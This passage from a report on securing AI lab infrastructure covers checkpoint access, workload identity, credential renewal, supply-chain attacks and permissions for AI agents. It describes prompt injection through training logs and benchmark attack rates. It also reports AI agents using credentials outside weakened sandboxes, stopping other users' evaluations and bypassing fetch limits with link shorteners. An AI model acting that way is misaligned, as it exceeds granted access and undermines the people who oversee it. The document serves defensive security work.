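| Restart | Read the latest checkpoint, possibly from a new machine | After each failure |
| Finish | Write the final checkpoint | Once |

The run does not need to delete checkpoints or read those of other runs. It also does not need to deploy its final checkpoint, because that is a separate release decision.

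In *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), Lablup, which makes software for managing AI clusters, analysed 55 days of a training campaign on 60 machines with eight chips each, plus three spares. The campaign saved 523 checkpoints, about one every two and a quarter hours for most of the period. At start-up, each machine read about 200 gigabytes from storage over 25 minutes, then almost nothing, because the data was in memory. The campaign therefore used its read permission very little, but could need it again at any moment.

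Failures make it hard to predict when a machine will need to read a training job's weights. Lablup cites Meta's count of 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. Developers commonly restart the whole job from the last checkpoint, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes. The replacement task may load the checkpoint on a different server, according to *AIReSim* (2026), so a server that was not previously part of the run may need to read its weights.

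Having a person approve each of these restarts would take too long. If each of Meta's 419 interruptions had meant a 20-minute wait for an approver, the run would have been idle for 140 hours, wasting up to $7 million of computing time at $3 per chip-hour. Whoever approves the run therefore has to approve its restarts in advance, and software has to check that each one is a restart of the same run.

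### How a job proves what it is

The simplest way to give a program access is to put a password in a file. Anyone who can read the file can copy the password, which often never expires. A *workload identity* avoids this by identifying a running program from what it is and where it runs. SPIFFE is an open standard for such identities, and SPIRE is software that implements it. Using the process in SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts*, Ines's run could get access to storage as follows.

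1. The lab registers the run on a SPIRE server. The entry pairs a name for the run with the conditions that a program must meet to receive that name, such as a particular service account.
2. Each machine proves its own identity. A small program on it, the SPIRE agent (ordinary software, not an AI agent), sends the server evidence such as an identity document from the cloud provider or proof that it holds a key in a security chip. The server verifies this.
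3. The server sends the agent the entries for that machine and signs a short-lived certificate for each.
4. The run asks the agent for its identity, without presenting a password. The agent checks with the operating system which process is asking, and with the scheduling software how that process came to be there.
5. If the answers match an entry, the agent gives the run the matching certificate.
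6. The run presents the certificate to the lab's access broker. The broker checks that the run's grant is still active and issues a one-hour storage token.

The lab adds the last step itself, because SPIFFE only establishes which program is asking, as *Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026) points out. If the lab skips the broker and gives the run's name a permanent permission in the storage system, the run has standing access even though its certificates still expire on schedule. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026), a proposed security design for AI agents, uses the published standard RFC 8693 to exchange the certificate for a narrow, short-lived token. It also binds the token to a measurement of the protected environment where the program runs, so that a hijacked host cannot reuse the token.

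The conditions in the first step determine how much the identity proves. If the only condition is a service account, every job under that account gets the same identity. Palo Alto Networks lists stronger evidence, including a hash (a short fingerprint) of the program file and the ID of its software image, the package of files from which it starts. But most training programs are Python scripts, for which the operating system treats the Python interpreter as the program file, so the hash is the same whether the script is legitimate or malicious. The image ID covers scripts inside the image but not those that the job loads from shared storage.

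### Sixty days of one-hour credentials

With one-hour credentials, a 60-day run has to renew its credential 60 × 24 = 1,440 times. If each renewal succeeds 99.99 per cent of the time and the run never retries, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9999¹⁴⁴⁰, or about 13 per cent. If each of the 60 machines renews its own credential, the lab should expect eight or nine failures in 86,400 renewals, any of which can stop the entire run by making one machine drop out.

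Renewals often fail because the broker or the network is down, and then a retry one second later fails too. The run should therefore start renewing well before the credential expires and keep trying until it succeeds. If failures were independent, a single retry would nearly solve the problem. Both attempts would fail once in 100 million times, and the chance of any double failure in 86,400 renewals would be below 0.1 per cent.

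| The run renews a one-hour credential after | Renewals per machine in 60 days | Longest broker outage it is sure to survive |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 1,440 | None |
| 40 minutes | 2,160 | 20 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 2,880 | 30 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 5,760 | 45 minutes |

If a run renews its credential every half hour instead of waiting for it to expire, the extra load is trivial and security is only slightly weaker. A thief who copies the newest credential at a random moment can use it for 45 minutes on average, rather than 30.

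A *grace period* allows for outages that last longer still. If the storage system accepts credentials for ten minutes after they expire, every stolen credential also works for ten minutes longer. It is better to build the grace period into the training program, which needs to write only its logs to storage between checkpoints. When the credential expires, the program can keep training, hold the next checkpoint in memory or on an encrypted local disk, and write it to storage once the broker is back. The lab loses work only if a machine fails before then.

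The run could also go without a write credential between checkpoints. At the pace Lablup measured, a 60-day run saves about 650 checkpoints. If it got a new ten-minute token for each one, it would have write access for about 108 hours in total instead of 1,440. But an intruder inside the run can request a token at any time, so the shorter access time helps only if the broker refuses requests made outside the checkpoint schedule.

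Fermilab, an American particle physics laboratory, has used renewable tokens for all its distributed computing jobs since early 2023. *Fermilab's Transition to Token Authentication* (Dykstra, Altunay and colleagues, 2025) explains that the laboratory's access tokens last three hours because they are sent to many machines, where they are most likely to be stolen. Fermilab does not make them expire sooner, so that its staff have time to step in when a service breaks. The CMS particle physics experiment has tested the same tools for sending fresh tokens to long-running jobs around the world (*CMS Token Transition*, 2025).

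Fermilab's three-hour tokens depend on much longer-lived ones. A central vault keeps a four-week refresh token, which it can renew indefinitely, and the user holds a seven-day token that allows requests to the vault. Automated accounts, which Fermilab calls "robots", also depend on a long-lived login credential that a central service keeps for them. This is a sensible way to protect the exposed machines, but it moves the standing privilege to the vault rather than removing it. For model weights, the broker should stop renewing access at the run's approved end date unless a person approves an extension.

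### Who inherits the run's access

A training run that keeps renewing its credential for two months has access for two months. Expiry still limits how long a thief can use a credential copied to another machine, and the access ends when the run does. But an attacker inside the run can use its access directly, without copying a credential. They also don't have to wait for a grant to begin, as an attacker in Ines's account would, because the run always has one.

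Someone who can submit their own jobs may also be able to use the access given to other jobs. Many clusters use Kubernetes, an open-source system that runs programs on a group of machines and divides the cluster into partitions called namespaces. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns that anyone who can create jobs in a namespace implicitly gains access to its secrets and storage volumes, and can act as any service account in it. If Ines's jobs share a namespace with the flagship run, for example, she can read the run's checkpoints by starting a job under its service account. The guide advises operators to treat boundaries within a namespace as weak. A flagship run should therefore have its own namespace, and only an approved release process should be able to submit jobs there.

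Someone may also alter a job that another person submitted. Orca Security found a way to do this in Azure Machine Learning, Microsoft's service for building and training models. The service automatically creates scripts that start each part of a pipeline and keeps them in a storage account. Anyone who can change those scripts can run code with the permissions of the machine that executes them. Under default settings, this could give an attacker control of the customer's Azure subscription, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Privilege Escalation Flaw Found in Azure Machine Learning Service*. Microsoft told Orca that the service was working as intended. Customers therefore have to assume that anyone who can write to that storage account can do anything the machines can do.

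The most direct route is to open a shell (a command line) inside the running job, as engineers routinely do when a job hangs. The shell gives them the weights in memory, the current storage token and the ability to request the next one. In Kubernetes, even a permission that looks read-only can be enough. The guide singles out the right to "get" the nodes/proxy resource, which lets its holder run commands in every container on a machine and bypass the audit log. Monitoring tools should not have that permission on machines that hold weights.

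### Narrower permissions and signed code

A lab can limit the access an intruder gains by taking over a training run by giving each run its own identity, restricting what that identity may do with checkpoints, and running only reviewed, signed code.

| What the intruder does | One shared account for all jobs | Own identity, write-only checkpoints | The same, with signed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submits a new job | Reads every checkpoint the account can open | Reads only what the broker approves for the new job | Cannot start it without a signature |
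| Alters the run's program | Reads every checkpoint | Gets this run's current weights | Cannot start the altered program |
| Opens a shell in the run | Reads every checkpoint | Gets this run's current weights | Gets this run's current weights, unless the lab blocks shells |
| Takes over the machine | Reads every checkpoint | Gets the weights in memory and other jobs' credentials on that machine | The same |

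Giving Ines's run its own identity lets the lab limit it to reading one dataset and one starting checkpoint, and writing to one folder. The storage log then shows which run accessed a file, and an administrator can cut off one run without stopping the others. The lab should never reuse a run's name. In Kubernetes, someone who creates an account with a deleted user's name can inherit that user's remaining rights, and reusing run names could cause a similar problem.

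*Write-only* access lets the run add checkpoints but not open old ones. It must also block overwriting and deleting, or an intruder could destroy two months of work. Storage on Lablup's cluster grew by about 510 terabytes over the 55 days, mostly because of checkpoints, so an intruder with read access could have copied hundreds of versions. But the newest version is usually the most worth stealing, and the run has that in memory whatever its storage permissions, so write-only access mainly protects other models and earlier checkpoints of this one.

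Restarts need an exception, which the lab can give to a separate loading program. When the scheduler reports a failure, the broker lets the loader read the latest checkpoint for as long as loading takes. Lablup counted 20 such loads in 55 days, with a median loading time of 31 minutes, so the loader would have needed read access for roughly ten hours, less than 1 per cent of the period. The lab can also run the loader on only a few machines. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a system in which some machines read the checkpoint and pass it to the rest. The purpose was speed, but the design also means that fewer machines need permission to read storage.

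An attacker could crash a run to make the loader start. A cap on automatic restarts would help, but it has to be high. In the 12 series of automatic retries that Lablup studied, the software made 73 attempts, about six per series, and only four series succeeded. A lab that required a person to step in after the second attempt would often have to wake someone for an ordinary fault, such as a broken cable.

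The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* sets the strictest rule about code. Inside its isolated Weight Enclaves, a lab may run only programs it has tested against the threat from state attackers and signed. The standard also prohibits interactive coding environments there. Elsewhere in the protected network, a lab may run code that has not had full human review, mainly for experiments that AI models write and run themselves. Those experiments must stay in confined machines with limited privileges.

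This rule would forbid the isolated workspaces in which researchers run their own code on loaded weights. Ines would have to write a program, try it on a small model, have it signed and then send it into the enclave. That works well for her search through 64 checkpoints, because one signed program can take the checkpoint's number as an input, but it works badly when she needs each result to decide what program to write next. If signing takes half a day, signing ten such programs takes a working week. The rule suits a training run much better, because the same program runs for months and has to be signed only once.

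The signature has to cover everything that can change what the program does, including libraries, start-up scripts and configuration files. Otherwise an attacker can leave the signed program alone and alter a file it loads, as with the scripts in Azure. Checkpoints in some formats can also contain code that runs when a program opens them. A signature shows only that somebody approved the code, so if a reviewer misses a hidden flaw in a library, the lab will sign the library with the flaw in it.

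The SL5 standard warns that an attacker might extract data by chaining together operations that the lab has authorised individually. It suggests that chips could verify the whole sequence of operations, or that labs could merge operations into larger units and check each unit in advance. The standard's *Open Questions* include whether either method is feasible for training, fine-tuning and interpretability. Interpretability looks hardest, because researchers often want to run a sequence that nobody has run before.

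### Shared storage, machines and notebooks

Per-run permissions work only if the storage system can enforce them. Many clusters keep checkpoints on a shared file system, as Lablup's did. Ordinary file permissions on such a system don't expire, so they give standing access. *Twelve quick tips for designing AI-driven HPC workflows* (2026), a guide for life scientists who use shared clusters, warns that default permissions are rarely sufficient. It recommends restricting access to logs as well as checkpoints, and keeping raw data out of uncontrolled temporary folders.

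A lab can use tools outside the file system to make file permissions temporary. The scheduler can attach only the run's own folder when the run starts and detach it at the end. A cleanup program can remove old permissions each night, though people may not notice for months if it stops working. Withholding the decryption key is more reliable, because it keeps the files unreadable even if the permission is still there.

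An administrator of a machine can still read the memory of every program on it, including the weights, the storage token and the certificates the SPIRE agent holds. SPIRE limits the damage by sending each machine only the certificates for jobs registered to it. But Ines's run has to be able to move to a spare machine after a failure. If the lab registers the run for all 63 machines in advance, an administrator of any one of them may be able to get the run's certificate. Updating the registration each time the run moves is safer, but it adds a step that can fail during a restart.

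The best time to give an engineer administrator rights to a machine is after it has failed, because training has restarted elsewhere and the lab can wipe the machine's memory before the engineer logs in. Slow machines are harder to inspect safely because they still hold the weights, and removing one stops the run. Remote measurements can replace some logins. Lablup's cluster recorded about 750 kinds of measurement every 30 seconds, but training speed at each step was not among them, so its operators recognised slow machines only by comparing sessions.

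*Confidential computing* runs a program in a part of the processor that the rest of the machine cannot read. It is meant to protect the weights even from the machine's administrator, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends it for weights and training code. The SL5 standard would also require AI chips to prove their identity and firmware before they receive sensitive data. Current chips fall short of SL5. According to the standard, the memory protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips relies on secure hardware in the host's main processor, and commercial products are not designed to resist physical attacks. A lab that uses current chips still has to control who administers its machines.

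Notebooks, which let a researcher type code and see the result immediately, have several of these problems at once. A session may stay open for weeks, runs whatever the researcher types, and often uses a shared service account. NetSPI's *Hijacking Azure Machine Learning Notebooks (via Storage Accounts)* describes how someone with excessive storage permissions could run code in other people's notebooks. Each notebook should have its own identity and close when idle. Unless it runs in an isolated workspace, it should have access only to small or public models.

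### Secrets in build systems

Before a training run starts, a build system usually assembles the training program from source code, tests it and publishes the result. The build system needs credentials for code repositories, storage and package registries, and often stores them as secrets. Any tool that runs during the build may be able to read them.

In March 2026, attackers used a security scanner to steal such secrets. Thousands of software projects run the scanner, Aqua Security's Trivy, in their build systems. According to Trend Micro, an attacker exploited a misconfigured workflow in Trivy's own build system in late February and stole an automated account's access token. Aqua disclosed this on 1 March and began to replace its credentials, but it did not revoke them all at once. The replacement took a few days, during which the attacker could have used a still-valid token to steal the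 new secrets, according to the GCVE (2026) vulnerability record. On 19 March, credential-stealing code appeared in official Trivy releases. Microsoft (2026) attributes this to access left over from the earlier incident.

LiteLLM, a Python package that connects programs to many companies' AI models, ran Trivy in its builds. Its developers believe attackers got in through Trivy, according to the notice quoted in METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*. On 24 March, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which stayed available for about 40 minutes (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026, *Security Townhall Updates*). These versions collected cloud credentials, Kubernetes secrets and database passwords from the machines that installed them. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* puts LiteLLM's downloads at over 95 million a month, which averages about 88,000 in 40 minutes, though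 many of those would have been for older versions. People who ran LiteLLM's official container image were safe because it specified exact versions of its components.

Short-lived credentials would have helped with part of this. *Establishing Workload Identity for Zero Trust CI/CD* (2025) proposes giving each build a SPIFFE identity when it runs, so that the build system has no stored secret to steal. A token taken in February would probably have been useless by March. But a malicious scanner inside a build can steal a fresh credential and use it within seconds. To prevent that, the lab has to run the scanner separately from the step that publishes the software, under an identity that can only read source code. LiteLLM similarly rebuilt its release process with isolated environments and a stricter separation of releases, according to its *Security Update* (2026).

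In 2024 OpenAI said it restricted who could create, open or trigger the build pipelines for its research infrastructure, to protect the secrets in them. It also required several people to approve changes before deployment. These rules make it harder for an intruder to start a malicious build, but they would not necessarily stop a compromised scanner from stealing secrets during an approved build. A lab that discovers such a theft should revoke every credential the build system could reach before issuing new ones, even though all builds will stop in the meantime.

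## Access for AI agents in research infrastructure

A lab can review and sign a training run's program in advance, but an AI agent chooses each action after seeing the result of the last one, so nobody can list its actions beforehand. Labs give agents access anyway because the work goes faster. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an estimate by the evaluator METR that AI speeds up research and development inside Anthropic about 1.9-fold, and possibly threefold. Anthropic wrote in *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) that a year earlier it would have refused to give its model Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Such access was routine by May 2026.

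### Why agents are harder to authorise

Any log line, web page or code comment an agent reads can change what it does, so signing its program is not enough to secure it. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) explains that at each step an agent passes the model everything it has collected, including text from strangers, and that by default it can call any of its tools at any time. An attacker who plants an instruction in that text (*prompt injection*) can use the agent's permissions without stealing a credential.

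*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) attributes the danger to combining untrusted text with authority to use consequential tools. If an agent reads the open web but has no permissions, it can do little worse than give its user a wrong answer. An agent that can open checkpoints is much closer to an ordinary program if it reads only reviewed files.

Agents are bad at resisting such attacks when they are carefully written. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models on 100 ordinary requests, each paired with five malicious texts, for a total of 500 attacks per model in each of two set-ups. On average, 90.55 per cent of attacks succeeded when the agent decided one step at a time, and 79.05 per cent when it wrote a plan first. More capable models tended to do worse because they were better at following complicated instructions, including the attacker's.

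Agents also use more access than they need even when nobody is attacking them. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that agents commonly chose a more powerful tool when a weaker one would have worked, especially after a temporary failure. For example, if a log service times out, an agent with checkpoint access might open a checkpoint instead. Instructions in the prompt helped only a little after such failures, but extra training helped considerably. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* describes an agent that was asked to end one evaluation and took down similar evaluations for all users. Permission to stop only the named job would have prevented this.

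Agents act too quickly for people to approve each action. An agent that acts every five seconds takes 720 actions an hour. If each approval took three minutes, the lab would need 36 people working full-time to keep up with one agent. Time limits also restrict agents less than they restrict people, since an agent working at that rate can take 2,880 actions during a four-hour grant. An agent's grant should therefore limit the number of actions and the amount of data as well as the time.

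Short grants also offer less protection when they are frequent. Suppose an agent works around the clock and receives ten half-hour grants a day at random times. A thief who controls the agent for an hour has a 46 per cent chance of finding access, by the same formula that gave a thief in Ines's account a 6 per cent chance. The thief could also have the agent request access, and that request would look like the agent's others.

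### Whose permissions the agent uses

A lab can let the agent use Ines's login, give it an identity of its own, or give it a *delegated grant*, which covers only what both Ines's permissions and the task allow.

| Arrangement | What the agent can reach | Whose name the log shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines's login | Everything Ines can reach | Ines's | A misled agent can use all her permissions |
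| Its own identity | Whatever its account can reach, whoever is asking | The agent's | People can use it to reach things they may not open themselves |
| Delegated grant | What Ines and the task both allow | Both | Somebody has to work out what the task needs |

Letting the agent borrow a login is the easiest option to set up, because the agent runs on Ines's laptop under her account. But if Tomas has approved four hours of checkpoint access for Ines, the agent gets it too, whatever it is working on. Borrowed logins can also undermine multi-party approval. If Ines is an approver for Tomas's team, an agent using her login may be able to approve a request that another agent filed using his.

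As with training runs, giving the agent its own workload identity makes its actions easier to trace and its access easier to cut off. But an agent shared by several teams needs access to all their files, so a researcher who cannot open another team's checkpoints can ask the agent to open them. Security engineers call this the *confused deputy* problem. The storage system checks the agent's permissions and cannot detect that the person behind the request lacks them.

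With a delegated grant, Ines logs in and states the task, and the access broker issues the agent a short-lived token. The token-exchange standard RFC 8693 includes a field for the party acting on a user's behalf, so the token can name both Ines and the agent. The token should expire as soon as the task ends or Ines loses the underlying permission. An agent that has only Ines's eligibility for access should still need the approval she would need.

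Many agents delegate parts of their work to other agents. Each helper should receive only part of the first agent's access, and its grant should expire no later than the first agent's. Even then, permissions can combine across agents, which is the main concern of *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*. Suppose one agent can read a checkpoint but cannot send data out, while another can send data out but cannot read checkpoints. If both can use the same folder, together they can leak the weights. Auditing each agent separately would miss this risk. The paper proposes looking for such combinations before any agent runs, when the system is being designed.

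### An agent that debugs a failed run

Suppose run FT-44 crashes at step 31,000 because its calculations have started producing invalid numbers. Ines asks an agent to find out why. The broker compares her permissions with the needs of the task:

| Resource | What Ines may do | What the task needs | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs and measurements from FT-44 | Read | Read | Read |
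| Source code for FT-44 | Read and change | Read | Read |
| System logs for the whole cluster | Nothing | Read, ideally | Nothing |
| Checkpoints from FT-44 | Request access | Nothing | Nothing |
| Cluster | Start jobs | One short test on a small model | One job, one machine, one hour |
| Report folder | Read and write | Add a report | Add new files |

The grant lasts two hours and allows 500 actions. The agent reads the logs from a central store, not through a shell on the training machine.

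Training programs sometimes print pieces of their training data into the logs, and that data may come from the open web. Suppose one piece contains an instruction for whoever is debugging the run to copy the latest checkpoint to a shared folder. An agent with Ines's login could make the copy if she had a checkpoint grant open at the time. If the agent has the delegated grant instead, the storage system refuses, and the refusal is a useful alarm because the task doesn't require a checkpoint.

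An attacker can still misuse the permissions the agent has, perhaps by getting it to save private source code where others can read it. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) calls this within-tool hijacking, in which the agent uses the intended tool but the attacker changes a detail such as the recipient. The grant should therefore name the exact report folder. The lab also has to remove passwords and tokens from the logs before the agent reads them, because those credentials could give it access to much more than the logs.

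If the agent needs information from the weights, such as which layer produced the invalid numbers, it can request a managed job that counts invalid values in each layer. For a model with 100 layers, the job returns 100 numbers, so a person can approve the job without letting the agent open the checkpoint.

### Tests of narrower permissions

Li and colleagues use a language model to turn the user's request into a list of permissions for that task, covering which tools the agent may use, where their inputs may come from and how much it may do. If the agent lacks a permission it needs, a separate model reviews the proposed action and can add the permission. *AGENTCAP* (2026) is stricter and rejects an action if the agent lacks a required permission, or if trusted information does not support a protected detail such as the recipient.

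Both papers used AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks such as handling email and making payments. Its original version has 97 tasks and 629 attack cases.

| Defence and model | Successful attacks without it | Successful attacks with it | Loss of useful work when nobody attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolFence, Qwen3-max | 21.2% | 0% | 2.0 points |
| AGENTCAP, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 points |
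| AGENTCAP, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 7.2 points |

AGENTCAP's percentages for GPT-4o correspond to a fall in successful attacks from 287 to 32 and a loss of three completed tasks out of 97. GPT-5.4 lost seven tasks. That seems a good trade for access to weights, though researchers will notice losing one task in 14. On the part of their tests where Li and colleagues also measured running time, ToolFence multiplied it by 1.63 and CaMeL, an earlier defence, by 12.95.

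*AGENTCAP* also compared its method with Progent, an earlier system that writes a policy for each task. Without attacks, GPT-4o agents completed 68.04 per cent of tasks under Progent and 78.35 per cent under AGENTCAP. Progent's policies often allowed only values predicted from the request, so they blocked legitimate actions that needed other values. This would probably hinder research more than office work. Ines's search through 64 checkpoints, for example, would soon stall under such a policy. A better rule would allow any checkpoint from the named series, up to a fixed number.

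Zero successes in 629 attempts from a fixed set of attacks is encouraging. It implies, with about 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than one in 200 attacks of the same kind would succeed. An attacker who has studied the defence would use a different kind, which this estimate does not cover. Office tasks also have clearer boundaries than debugging, so a lab would probably lose more useful work than these figures indicate.

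### Credentials within an agent's reach

A delegated grant does little to restrict an agent that can find a more powerful credential in a nearby file. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an agent can reach. In results Anthropic published in November 2026, Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39 per cent for the older Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

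*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) is Anthropic's account of its Siren test, which gave models routine tasks in faulty sandboxes and placed something outside that would help. Yang Liang (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, an article for the Chinese news site DoNews, reports 26 kinds of faulty sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios. The bait included files, credentials and simulated internet services. Some instructions pressed the model to search widely or hurry, but none authorised it to leave the sandbox. A second, working sandbox surrounded the faulty one. The models ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's products.

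Siren distinguishes between reaching for outside resources, using them, and using them without reasonable authorisation. Yang reports that the Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2 reached for outside resources, or tried to, in 21 to 32 per cent of scenarios. They used them without authorisation in only 0.6 to 1.6 per cent, compared with 12.7 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8 per cent for Mythos 5. The figures of 3.1, 3.3 and 39 per cent most likely include all use of outside resources, authorised or not. The newer models therefore still explore a good deal but seldom use the resources they find. Anthropic is not sure why they improved, though its researchers suspect that training on respecting boundaries helped.

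Even the lower rate matters for a lab that leaves credentials where agents can reach them. If its agents do 1,000 tasks a day and a useful credential is within reach in one task out of 100, they would use such a credential about once every three days at a rate of 3.1 per cent, and about four times a day at 39 per cent. Removing nine out of ten of those credentials would cut either figure tenfold, even if the model did not improve.

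An agent's credentials are safest when kept outside its sandbox. A gateway outside the sandbox can check the agent's request against the grant, attach the credential and forward the request to the storage system. The agent can still misuse whatever the gateway permits, but it cannot copy the credential or use it elsewhere. If an agent must hold a credential, narrow scope helps, as it did when an agent that OpenAI was testing took a credential at Hugging Face.

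The gateway has to check where a request ends up, because a rule that covers only the address the agent enters will miss a redirect. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool, and others in which it worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic found minimal real-world harm. Hiding data on a website does not protect it unless the site also checks permissions.

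Telling the model about its limits also helps. When O'Rahilly and Kaviani described the sandbox and its rules in the instructions, models reached outside it up to 96 per cent less often. They also told the models to stop and report if they lacked permission, so an agent has something useful to do when its grant is too narrow. Anthropic combined this with a tool for reporting faults and an automatic check on each action. According to Yang, unauthorised use then fell to zero for five models and 0.1 per cent for Mythos 5.

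Anthropic designed these scenarios to be tempting, so the percentages are not rates for ordinary work. In its monitoring of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of completions, which could still mean almost 100 cases per million. This is a different measure, and it covers only actions that the monitors noticed.

Models may also behave better because they recognise a test. In a separate set of behavioural audits, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test, and let this affect a substantive choice, in 43 per cent of transcripts. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. If Mythos 5.2 also recognised 43 per cent of the Siren scenarios and behaved well in all of those, its rate in the rest would be 3.1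 ÷ 0.57, or about 5.4 per cent, still far below 39. But if it recognised nearly all of them, the test would reveal little about its behaviour at work.

Siren also concerns what models do on their own. A model that ignores a credential it comes across may still use one if an attacker has planted an instruction to do so in a log, so a lab needs separate tests for prompt injection.

### Human approval or review by a model

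Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask users for permission at each turn. Anthropic found that users approved about 93 per cent of the requests and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. The approval rate alone does not prove carelessness, since most requests may have deserved approval.

In many products, Anthropic now uses *auto mode*, which checks an agent's actions before they run. *AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails* (Cross, 2026) reports that auto mode blocked 96 to 100 per cent of the unauthorised uses when Anthropic replayed recorded cases from Siren. An agent in a replay cannot try something else after being blocked, so the figure for live work could be lower.

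Model review is cheap enough to cover every action. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. At those prices, a review that reads 2,000 tokens and writes 50 would cost 1.8 cents. For an agent that takes 720 actions an hour, that is about $13 an hour, compared with 36 full-time approvers for human review. A smaller model would cost less.

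False alarms may disrupt work more than the reviews themselves. A classifier that Anthropic described in August 2026 blocks a flagged action, ends the task and alerts a person. If a reviewer of this kind wrongly flagged one harmless action in 200, an honest task with 200 actions would have a 63 per cent chance of ending early (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). The chance falls to 2 per cent if the reviewer is wrong once in 10,000 actions. A lab should measure the false-alarm rate on its own research work before letting a reviewer stop long jobs.

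The reviewing model should see the user's request, the grant and the proposed action, but as little as possible of the text the agent has read. Otherwise the same planted instruction could mislead both models. Li and colleagues isolate their reviewer for this reason. Too little context causes other mistakes, since an unusual command may make sense only to a reviewer that has seen the error message before it.

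For research infrastructure, it works best to have a model review an agent's actions within its grant and have people decide whether to widen the grant. If one action in 500 needs a wider grant, an agent that takes 720 actions an hour makes one or two such requests an hour, which take up about four minutes of an approver's time. ToolFence lets its reviewing model add missing permissions, which is reasonable when an agent needs another log file but a poor rule for flagship weights, because anyone who can mislead the model could get access to them at any hour.

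## Changing production configuration without standing access

Someone without access to the weights can still do serious harm by changing a live model's settings, because an altered system prompt or a disabled safety filter affects every user at once. Replacing the current model with an older version brings back weaknesses the developer has fixed, and monitors may miss this because the older version passed its tests when it was new.

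Permission to read these settings matters much less than permission to change them. Some developers publish their system prompts, and someone who knows how a filter works still has to find a way past it.

Short grants do little to protect settings. If Ines has write access for ten minutes, she can edit a prompt in seconds, and her edit stays in place after the broker withdraws her access. The usual solution is to give people no write access to live settings in normal work, even briefly, and to have a program make the changes they propose.

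### From proposal to release

Suppose Ines notices that the live model refuses to help with harmless chemistry homework, and she wants to change one line of its system prompt.

1. Ines edits a copy of the prompt in *version control*, a system that records who changed each file and can restore earlier versions. The live model stays the same.
2. Someone else who is responsible for that file compares the old and new wording and approves the change. If Ines then rewrites the line, she needs approval again.
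3. A program tests the new prompt on a fixed set of questions, including homework the model should help with and weapons questions it should refuse.
4. A build system that Ines cannot log in to packages the prompt with the filter settings and model version. It signs the package, along with a record of the files it used.
5. The release program checks the signature and the approval, then uses the new package for 1 per cent of conversations. If these go no worse than the rest, it extends the release in stages.
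6. If they do go worse, the program restores the previous package, which is called a rollback.

On a service with a million conversations an hour, a bad prompt would reach 10,000 conversations in the first hour instead of all million. But gradual release is poor at catching rare failures. If one conversation in a million is about making a biological weapon, a sample of 10,000 has only a 1 per cent chance of including one, so a broken filter would probably go unnoticed. The lab has to catch such faults with test questions before release.

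Google releases changes to its cloud services in similar stages, typically over a week, and does this for configuration and access lists as well as code. Cloudflare, which runs a large internet network, now also releases configuration changes gradually, as part of work that it says would have avoided two outages in late 2025.

### Google's automated production changes

Google's engineers have described working this way since at least 2019. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019) set out the rule that every production change must come from automation, pass a software check first or go through an audited emergency route. Part of its argument is that risk grows with the number of people who have access. Czapiński and Wolafka assumed that each service needs 14 engineers to share on-call duty, so 100 services give 1,400 people potentially dangerous access. If each has a 0.1 per cent chance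 of causing a major outage by mistake, the chance of at least one outage is about 1.4 per cent for a single team but more than 75 per cent for all 1,400 people.

They reviewed past incidents and estimated that the rule could have prevented or reduced about 13 per cent of the outages they considered relevant, and would save much more than it cost. The estimate is about outages, so it does not show how well the rule stops attackers.

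In *How Google SREs Modify Production Resources Securely & Safely*, Beekley and Bird (2022) describe how their security team at Google limited standing access to production. Engineers use automation where possible. Their next choice is a tool that guides them through fixed steps, followed by a single command that a colleague approves, with the emergency route as a last resort. In the year the team began enforcing this order, its use of approved manual commands fell by half, and nobody on the team had standing access that they could use alone. The team still replaces a few credentials by hand, because automating the task would save only a couple of hours a year.

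Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes how Borg, the system that runs programs on Google's machines, checks by default that a program's code and configuration came from reviewed files through a trusted build. Borg refuses to start a program that fails this check, even if the person launching it has permission to run programs. Lees and Chuvakin (2025) report in *How Google Does It* that by late 2025 Google was launching more than four billion containers (packaged programs) a week. That is about 6,600 a second, so people can review only the source files and the rules, and software has to check each launch.

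Lees and Chuvakin add that Google at first only monitored violations, which left its staff fixing problems they could have prevented. It now usually enforces the rules on new projects from the start. When engineers still need a production role, Google typically grants it for less than a day and audits requests to find work it could automate.

Google makes an exception for some work that is poorly suited to human review, including iterative development of machine-learning code, and uses other controls instead. Similarly, an AI lab could let researchers freely change prompts on a test copy of a model, as long as no customers use it.

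### Who controls the release program

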